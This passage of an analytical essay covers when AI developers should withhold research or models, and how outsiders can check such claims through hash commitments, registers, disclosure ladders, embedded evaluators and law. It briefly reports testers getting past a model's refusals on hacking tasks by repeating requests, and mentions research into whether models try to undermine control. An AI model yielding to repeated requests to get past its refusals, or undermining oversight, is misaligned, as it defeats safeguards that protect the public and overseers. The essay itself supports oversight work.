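The calculation also treats other developers' behaviour as fixed, and Shevlane and Dafoe object to this. They think researchers should disregard the argument that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and ask what they would want the whole field to do. Suppose L is 4 only because a second laboratory plans to publish then, expecting the first to do the same. If both withheld the result, L might be 10, and a ten-month delay would bring +20. A laboratory acting alone would gain at most +8. A field-wide rule could therefore be worth much more than one laboratory's delay, but a laboratory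 that follows the rule while others ignore it may only hurt defenders.

People can disagree about L even when they agree about the size of a danger. Whittlestone and Ovadya separate beliefs about whether withholding works from beliefs about its risks and about future needs. The formula leaves out the risks of withholding, such as giving a few wealthy groups and countries too much control over AI. Someone who expects much more dangerous systems soon might also accept a small loss now to establish good habits.

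### Estimates of the replication lag

The best current evidence on L comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI measured how far they trailed closed models between 1 January and 28 May 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open model and counted back to the last date when no model was significantly better. The gap averaged four months, or six months under a stricter test that required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the best estimated score on the earlier date.

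AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on simulated networks. It found that they were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at 6 to 7 months.

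| Estimate | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on a simulated network | Almost 7 months for the better open model |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

In the earlier example, a seven-month delay gives −1 if L is 4 and +14 if L is 7. The published estimates therefore differ too much to show whether such a delay would be harmful or quite useful.

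The true gap may be wider. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones. *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though private tests may exaggerate it if the outside companies hosting open models run them badly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cybersecurity when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, also performed significantly below the latest leading models.

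When open models catch up, attackers may gain more than they would have from a carefully controlled release. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. AISI estimated that a long attack on a simulated network cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5, although the cheaper model didn't get as far.

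### Why an unpublished idea is different

These figures are only rough proxies for the replication lag of an unpublished idea. Developers of open models can see what the leading closed models do and can often use them. They may also copy some abilities through distillation, or training one model on another's answers. The headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may help explain Kimi K3's weakness in cyberattacks. If a laboratory has never used an idea in a product, rivals have nothing to imitate and may not know that the idea works, so the lag could be years.

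The effect of withholding an idea could also be close to zero, because a rival may already have had the same idea and kept it secret. Staff who change jobs can take ideas with them, and competitors can learn what to build from a rumour, as may have happened with Claude in 2022. An average over many models is weak evidence about any one idea.

The relevant lag, L, also depends on the harm. If the concern is that criminals will use a model without safeguards, L should run until somebody releases a comparable open model. If the concern is a race, L should run only until the next serious competitor catches up, which may happen much sooner. The public figures count from a closed model's release, but staff may have been using it for weeks by then, as Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview.

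Others took six months to replicate GPT-2, but its method was already public, so this is also a poor guide to how long MIRI's research would take to replicate. If MIRI's abandoned theory was wrong, nobody may ever replicate it, but withholding it wouldn't have prevented any harm either.

### Whether to publish interpretability research

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside neural networks. Their work could let people check whether a model is pursuing the aims its developers intended. But understanding why a network works may also help someone build a better one, so safety researchers disagree about how much of this work to publish.

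Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan argued in 2023 that no single rule on publication fits all of this research. They thought the decision should depend on how much a finding helps alignment compared with capabilities, and suggested sharing the riskier findings with a small group of trusted people first. Bostrom similarly holds that developers should share safety techniques unless doing so reveals too much other information. But researchers can't always tell in advance what a finding will lead to, which is the difficulty MIRI described with its two analogies.

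The decision to publish or withhold a paper also depends on how researchers compare its effects on safety and capabilities research. Suppose a paper saves 100 safety researchers two months each and 1,000 capabilities researchers half a month each. Capabilities research gains more in total, 500 months compared with 200. But if the researchers in each field advance together, safety research moves ahead by two months and capabilities research by only half a month. Someone who wants safety methods to be ready before powerful AI arrives should therefore publish the paper. They should withhold it if it would instead save the capabilities researchers three months each.

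Sharing the paper privately could keep most of the safety benefit if the trusted group includes the people best able to use it. But it would exclude newcomers and researchers without connections to the group, who might notice something the group missed. A finding also becomes harder to contain as the group grows, as Conjecture's calculation about secrets showed.

### Safety research that needs released models

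Some safety research is impossible without a model's weights. A researcher who can only send questions to a model on a company's computers sees the answers but can't examine or change the calculations that produced them. EleutherAI, a research group that trains and publishes language models, has defended its releases partly by arguing that researchers outside the large companies need capable models to study safety.

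AISI, a government body, wrote in 2026 that certain kinds of safety research, including some of its own Model Transparency team's work, require access to model weights. It also warned in the same publication that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards.

EleutherAI's argument is strongest for models that are no longer among the most capable. Researchers can learn a lot about how neural networks work from a year-old model, and by then an equally capable open model usually exists, so publishing the weights adds little danger. The argument is weaker for a new model with unusual hacking skills, because researchers may not need that particular model's weights. Some dangerous behaviour might appear only in the most capable models, though. A developer could let selected researchers study the weights on its own computers, but it would then decide which researchers were suitable.

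Withholding can also make researchers repeat one another's work. Bostrom expected less duplication if developers gave up trade secrecy. Duplication is hard to measure, because people who repeat a secret experiment rarely find out. Failed ideas may account for much of it, since successful methods often show up in products eventually. If five laboratories each spend three months on the same failed idea and none reports the failure, they spend a total of 15 months on a result that one of them could have shared after three.

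### Sincere but harmful, selfish but helpful

A safety-oriented organisation can do harm by withholding research. If MIRI's unpublished ideas were useful only for safety, like interval arithmetic in its analogy, then h in the delay calculation was zero and b was not. Withholding them would then have been a loss from the first month, however sincere MIRI's fears were. Nobody outside MIRI can tell whether this happened.

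A selfish decision can likewise benefit everyone else. According to Sutskever, OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4 mainly to stop rivals copying it quickly. If this preserved more of OpenAI's lead, it may have left more room for caution, although OpenAI could have used that lead simply to make money. Rivals can also use a safety method that a company published only to improve its reputation.

Outsiders therefore need different evidence to judge the effect of withholding and the motive for it. The effect depends on how long others took to catch up, whether defenders used the time, and which researchers had to do without the result. To judge the motive, outsiders still have to ask whether a developer indifferent to safety would have done the same. A long replication lag shows that withholding could have protected people for a while, but the lag would have been just as long if the developer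 had only wanted to protect a trade secret.

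## How outsiders can check a claim to have withheld something

Outsiders need to know that a developer really withheld something before they ask why it did so or what withholding achieved. Anthropic has in effect made five claims about the first Claude: the model existed in the spring of 2022, it was good enough to start a race, the company held it back from that summer, the company kept holding it back until the danger had passed, and the reason was safety. Good evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

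| Part of the claim | What can test it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The result or model existed | Hash commitment, confidential review | Whether it was any good |
| It had the stated power or danger | Government testing, confidential review | Whether this was why the developer withheld it |
| The developer held it back from the stated date | Register of withheld results, dated decision record | Whether anyone received it privately |
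| It stayed held back, including from internal commercial use | Embedded evaluators, usage logs, whistleblowers | Hidden copies, and products trained on its output |
| The reason was safety | Dated decision record, interviews with staff | Whether people wrote or said what they thought |

### Hash commitments

A developer can use a hash commitment to prove that it had a document by a certain date without showing the document to anyone. The technique has four steps.

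1. The developer writes down what it is withholding and adds a long random string of characters.
2. It runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a fingerprint of 64 characters. Changing one comma gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one.
3. It publishes the fingerprint somewhere that other people archive, so that it can't change the date later.
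4. Months or years afterwards, it publishes the file, and anyone can hash it again to see whether the fingerprints match.

The random string stops a rival from guessing what the file says and hashing likely wordings until one matches.

A matching hash proves that the file existed, unchanged, by the date the developer published the hash. It doesn't prove that anything in the file is true, since a developer could hash a description of a model it never built. Hashing the model itself is therefore better. If Anthropic had published a hash of Claude's weights in the summer of 2022 and kept the file, an independent tester could now run that exact version and judge whether it was fit to sell. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes that safety researchers publish hashes of all their important files, so that nobody can swap one unnoticed before an audit.

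The main loophole is to commit to many documents and reveal only one. Suppose a laboratory hashes notes on 50 ideas, each marked as too dangerous to publish, and each idea has a 2% chance of proving important. There is a 64% chance that at least one will. The laboratory can then reveal that note, look far-sighted, and keep quiet about the other 49. It could also hash two memos about the same model, one citing safety and one citing profit, and later reveal whichever was more useful.

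Outsiders can close this loophole by giving credit only for hashes on a single numbered list that the developer named in advance. By a set date, the developer would have to publish the file behind each hash, or show it to an independent reviewer if publishing it would be dangerous. Any file kept secret without explanation would count against the developer.

### Registers, time locks and decision records

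Such a list could also serve as a register of withheld results, with a date, a broad category and a reason for each entry. This would make the developer's silence easier to interpret, because outsiders could see how many results it says it is withholding and ask about the rest. But a register would also give rivals hints, and Conjecture, which hid the number of its secret projects even from most of its own staff, would probably have objected. Using broad categories and publishing quarterly would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

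A government could keep the register confidential instead. Anthropic (2023) proposed a similar system for large training runs to the US government. Before training began, a developer would tell its national government the model's specifications, the computing infrastructure, the expected completion date and its safety plans. This would have given the government a dated record of the first Claude without alerting OpenAI. The system wouldn't have covered most of MIRI's results, which were ideas and small programs.

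A time lock commits the developer to releasing the withheld material later. In the simplest version, a trustee holds a copy and publishes it on an agreed date. A developer that trusts nobody can encrypt the file so that opening it takes years of computing, but the release date is then hard to control. The cryptographer Ron Rivest set a puzzle of this kind in 1999 and expected it to take about 35 years. A programmer solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing.

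Time locks suit secrets that become less dangerous with age, such as a software flaw that the maker will soon patch. Agreeing to a time lock also makes it less likely that a company is hiding an embarrassing safety test result, because it would not want that result to come out at all. It is weaker evidence against commercial secrecy, because many trade secrets are worth little after two or three years.

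To learn why a developer withheld something, outsiders need records from the time of the decision. A useful memo would list who made the decision, the alternatives they considered, the revenue or credit they expected to lose, and what would change their minds. If the developer publishes a hash of the memo that day, outsiders can later check that it hasn't been changed.

A claim to have delayed a model is hard to check without dates. Zico Kolter chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a board committee that can delay releases. He testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models" and that its requests for more data had delayed others, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring. The campaign found this encouraging but noted that the testimony lacked details of when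 and why. Sworn testimony is better evidence than a press release, but outsiders can't tell from Kolter's how long the delays lasted or whether the models were ready to sell.

Lawsuits can also force a company to disclose records it would never volunteer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents showing a loss of control. The case could produce internal documents about how OpenAI decides what to hold back, although courts often keep commercially sensitive evidence sealed.

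### Letting one outsider look

A developer that can't publish a result can show it to a reviewer who promises confidentiality. The reviewer can confirm that the result exists and judge how powerful it is. Other people have to trust the reviewer, which is why Open Philanthropy's confidential reading of logical induction did less for MIRI than the later public praise.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has done this kind of review for several companies. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. METR saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version of the report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR tried to mark each conclusion that depended on private evidence, so readers can see which ones they have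 to take on trust.

The terms were less reassuring when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI gave METR a version of the model without the usual safeguards and let it read the model's raw reasoning. But METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post, and readers can't tell whether METR changed anything to get that approval. To check a developer's claims, an outsider needs the right to publish unwelcome findings at least as much as access to the model.

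### The disclosure ladder

Navaie, of Lancaster University, wants researchers to treat secrecy as a matter of degree. His proposed code for AI safety research includes a "disclosure ladder" with four levels. The last column of the table applies the ladder to an idea for building AI systems that people can understand, along with some test software, which is the kind of result MIRI withheld.

| Level | What the researchers release | A MIRI-style result |
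|---|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data where the law permits, tests, overall results and a summary of what is uncertain | A full paper with the software |
| L1, public with redactions | The same, without details that would make AI more capable or help an attacker | The problem, the aims and the failed attempts, without the key method |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders who agree to terms | The key method, to a few researchers at other alignment groups |
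| L3, delayed release | The existence of the result and the reason for withholding it now, and the material once the risk has fallen | A dated notice now, and the method after a set review |

L1 works well when the dangerous part is easy to remove, as it was for OpenAI, which could publish the GPT-2 paper without the full model's weights. With a MIRI-style result, the idea itself may be dangerous, and a paper without it might contain little more than the problem. L2 would suit MIRI better, since members of the three alignment teams it recommended in 2018 could have told donors whether the research looked promising. L3 is not stricter than L2 in every respect, and a laboratory could use both by showing the method to a few people now and to everyone later.

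No level allows a laboratory to hide that it is withholding something. This is the biggest difference from MIRI's rule, under which outsiders never learned how many results there were.

Navaie worries that citing danger could become "a cover for selective opacity", so he adds a procedure for deciding when to restrict a result. A committee of at least three people, including an outside safety reviewer and an outside expert, records who could misuse the result, how much harm they could do, what precautions are feasible, which level applies and when to reconsider. If the knowledge is proprietary, a company may replace the outside expert with its own safety team, but important safety claims still need a named external reviewer. A public log lists the level, the type of material, the review date and the members' names. Anyone can challenge the decision, and at least half of the people who hear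 the challenge must be new.

A review date might have made a difference at MIRI after its leaders largely gave up on the hidden programme in 2020, because someone would have had to release the research or give a current reason for withholding it. However, Navaie requires less when less depends on a claim. For exploratory work, he expects little more than clear labels on conjectures, a note of the uncertainties and a list of conflicts of interest. Much of MIRI's early research would have fallen under these lighter requirements.

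The ladder is only a proposal, and AI alignment research has little outside checking so far. Navaie looked at ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or attack on its main claim. The sample is very small and he coded it alone, but the result suggests that researchers would have to build most of this system from scratch.

### Evaluators inside the companies

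Reviewers see only what a developer sends them, but an embedded evaluator works inside the company with continuing access to its models and records, and can examine them directly. On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to bring in evaluators with access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same. By the end of November, Anthropic had largely kept its promise with one organisation, while OpenAI had signed agreements for pilots with much narrower access.

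Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports the terms Anthropic announced on 15 October. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or its practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR may object publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what it had to remove. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

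Such access could test whether a withheld model has stayed out of internal commercial use, which is the part of the claim that is hardest to check from outside. Someone who can see the company's systems can find out which teams run the model and for what purpose. This access is less useful for checking claims about withheld capabilities research, because the ban on sharing model architecture covers some of what Anthropic most wants to keep from rivals. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company fears leaks through evaluators who also work for other developers, but that it generally tries to share even this information, after internal approval, when enough depends on it.

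OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine attempts to control them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

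An outsider may be allowed to examine a withheld model but not to publish the results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, due to start in early December, in which Transluce staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Their unredacted findings will go to the board's Safety and Security Committee, but the agreement prevents them from publishing results about internal-only models. Withheld models are often internal-only, so Transluce might confirm that one was as dangerous as OpenAI said and be unable to tell the public.

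Apollo's terms create a similar problem for checking motives. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger TheZvi, quotes a rule that Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a model was off the market because of a chip shortage, OpenAI could decline to confirm this. Apollo would still have some protection, because it could report the refusal and how it limited Apollo's conclusions.

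TheZvi welcomed the pilots but argued that they fall well short of what Altman promised. The assessors have no access to the company's internal chat, can speak to only some of its staff, and will not examine whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. On this evidence the critics are right, although OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

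### Governments, laws and employees

Government testing came earlier but depends on the developer's consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) calls its agreements with both institutes voluntary. The American institute, CAISI, had early access to the company's ChatGPT Agent and later found two flaws that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. The British one, AISI, tested Mythos Preview while the public had no access. But a developer that had exaggerated a model's danger could choose not to invite either institute.

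Illinois will be stricter. SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026, requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance from 1 January 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The threshold would exempt a group as small as MIRI. The auditors will also be checking whether a company met its obligations, and none of these requires it to explain why it didn't publish a paper.

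New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A report of an incident involving an unreleased model could reveal that the model exists and what it can do. A public register of AI auditors, such as the one set out in California's AB 1405, might help people find a competent auditor and report a bad one, but it would not require developers to let anyone inspect their models.

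| Check | Position at the end of November 2026 | Does it reach unreleased models? | Does it reach unpublished research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK government testing | Under way, by voluntary agreement | Yes, if the developer agrees | No |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | METR in place | Yes | Partly, without model architecture |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Agreements signed for short pilots | Selected models, with limits on publication | Selected safety tests and training records |
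| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from January 2028 | Possibly, if a developer's obligations cover them | Probably not |
| New York RAISE Act | In effect from January 2027 | Mainly through incident reports | No |
| Register of auditors (California AB 1405) | Concerns auditors, not models | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection (California SB 53) | In force since January 2026 | Yes, for serious dangers | Only if it concerns such a danger |

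Employees often know what outsiders are trying to find out. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing serious risks when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It probably would not protect someone who reports only that the company cited safety to hide a trade secret.

Employees may feel that even talking to authorised evaluators is risky. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Evaluators will learn less about why a company made its decisions if its employees are afraid to talk to them.

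### Chosen reviewers, missing evidence and leaks

OpenAI and Anthropic choose their evaluators, and sometimes pay them. Anthropic is funding the work of Accenture, a consulting firm it already runs a joint business group with, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends.

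A developer can weaken a review by choosing which verdict to publish, even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose a reviewer supports 90% of true claims and, by mistake, 20% of false ones. A favourable review is then 4.5 times as likely for a true claim as for a false one. If the developer can privately consult three such reviewers and publish only a favourable verdict, it will get at least one for almost every true claim and for 49% of false ones, so the ratio falls to about 2. Outsiders should therefore ask how many reviewers the developer consulted, as well as what the published review concluded.

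Insurers might be more independent, because they would lose money if they were too trusting. They currently lack a trusted third party to assess the risks of advanced AI. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that the FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law, would turn independent verification into a profession and let insurers cover those risks.

No reviewer can easily prove that a developer did not use something. A copy of the weights may sit on a company machine that no evaluator knows about, which is a smaller version of Patell and Guest's problem of secret data centres. A developer can also profit from a withheld model without selling access to it, by training a commercial model on its answers. Usage logs help, but they can be enormous. When METR and another nonprofit investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, they had six days on site and so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents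 to read it. Mother Jones reports that one of the investigators found the agents' analysis often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

Checking can also spread the secret. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping it, the figure Conjecture used for its own staff, a team of six has a 74% chance of keeping it. Thieves also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Anthropic tries to limit the danger by keeping the METR team's work from other METR researchers. Technical methods may eventually help. MINT Research describes a pilot involving Google DeepMind that protected at least the evaluator's secrets, by letting testers question a model without Google seeing their questions.

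Motive is the only part of the claim that inspection cannot observe directly. People who know that outsiders will read a memo may write it with those readers in mind. A reviewer can reduce this problem by comparing the memo with documents the company produced for other purposes. If the memo estimates that withholding the model cost $200 million, sales forecasts and chip orders from the same month should suggest that the company had expected to sell it.

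### The cheapest useful package

A developer could take four inexpensive steps that would let outsiders check much of its claim to have withheld something for safety, none of which requires a team of six evaluators.

- It keeps one public, numbered register and adds an entry within a week of each decision to withhold something.
- Each entry includes the hash of a memo that describes the result, the danger, the expected loss and the conditions for release. For a model, the entry also includes a hash of the weights.
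- Each year an outside reader, whom the developer neither pays nor chooses alone, opens a random sample of the memos. The reader publishes answers to fixed questions about whether the result exists, how dangerous it is, what it would have been worth and whether the developer has used it.
- Every entry has a date by which the developer must release the material or give a current reason for keeping it back.

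Hashing takes seconds and writing a memo might take an afternoon, so most of the work falls to the reader. A small sample is enough to make false entries risky. If 5 of 20 entries are false and the reader opens 4 at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry is 72%. Even MIRI could have done this in 2018 by showing the details of only a few results to one trusted person.

The most useful line in the memo is the expected loss. In the earlier example, outsiders thought the loss was equally likely to be 30 or 70, and withholding had a likelihood ratio of only 2 because an indifferent developer would also withhold at 30. Suppose the memo's reader sees the company's forecasts and identifies the correct figure nine times out of ten. If the reader reports 70, the ratio rises to 10. It would still rise to 4 if the reader were right three times out of four.
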